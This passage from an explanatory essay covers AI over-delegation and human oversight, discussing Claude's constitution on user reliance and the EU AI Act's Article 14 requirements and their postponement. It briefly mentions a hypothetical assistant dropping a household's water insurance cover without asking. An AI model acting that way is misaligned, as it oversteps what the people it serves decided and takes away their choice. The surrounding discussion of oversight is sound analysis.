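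Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude comes closer to addressing over-delegation. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but their reliance is harder to justify if they have said they want to improve. Deployers can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests.

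The household would presumably endorse not having to fill in five quote forms, but not the assistant dropping the water cover without asking. To apply the test, though, the model has to guess what people would think on reflection, and some product settings, such as auto mode, discourage it from asking clarifying questions.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these duties legal requirements, but Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These are either stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A system that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while an assistant that helps a family choose home insurance probably wouldn't be.

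The requirements don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Under the first paragraph of the article, which INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The original 2024 text, which Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, reproduces, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. They must be able to:

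- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement for a safe state goes beyond what many stop buttons do, since they leave work half-finished. The duty to support awareness of automation bias may achieve less, because participants in the study by Wang, Goyal and colleagues often misjudged what had influenced them.

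The list also sets out what overseers must be able to do, but not how many errors they should catch. A recruiter could have a warning, an override and a stop button and still accept nearly every bad ranking. It is unclear whether a regulator would call that effective oversight under the first paragraph.
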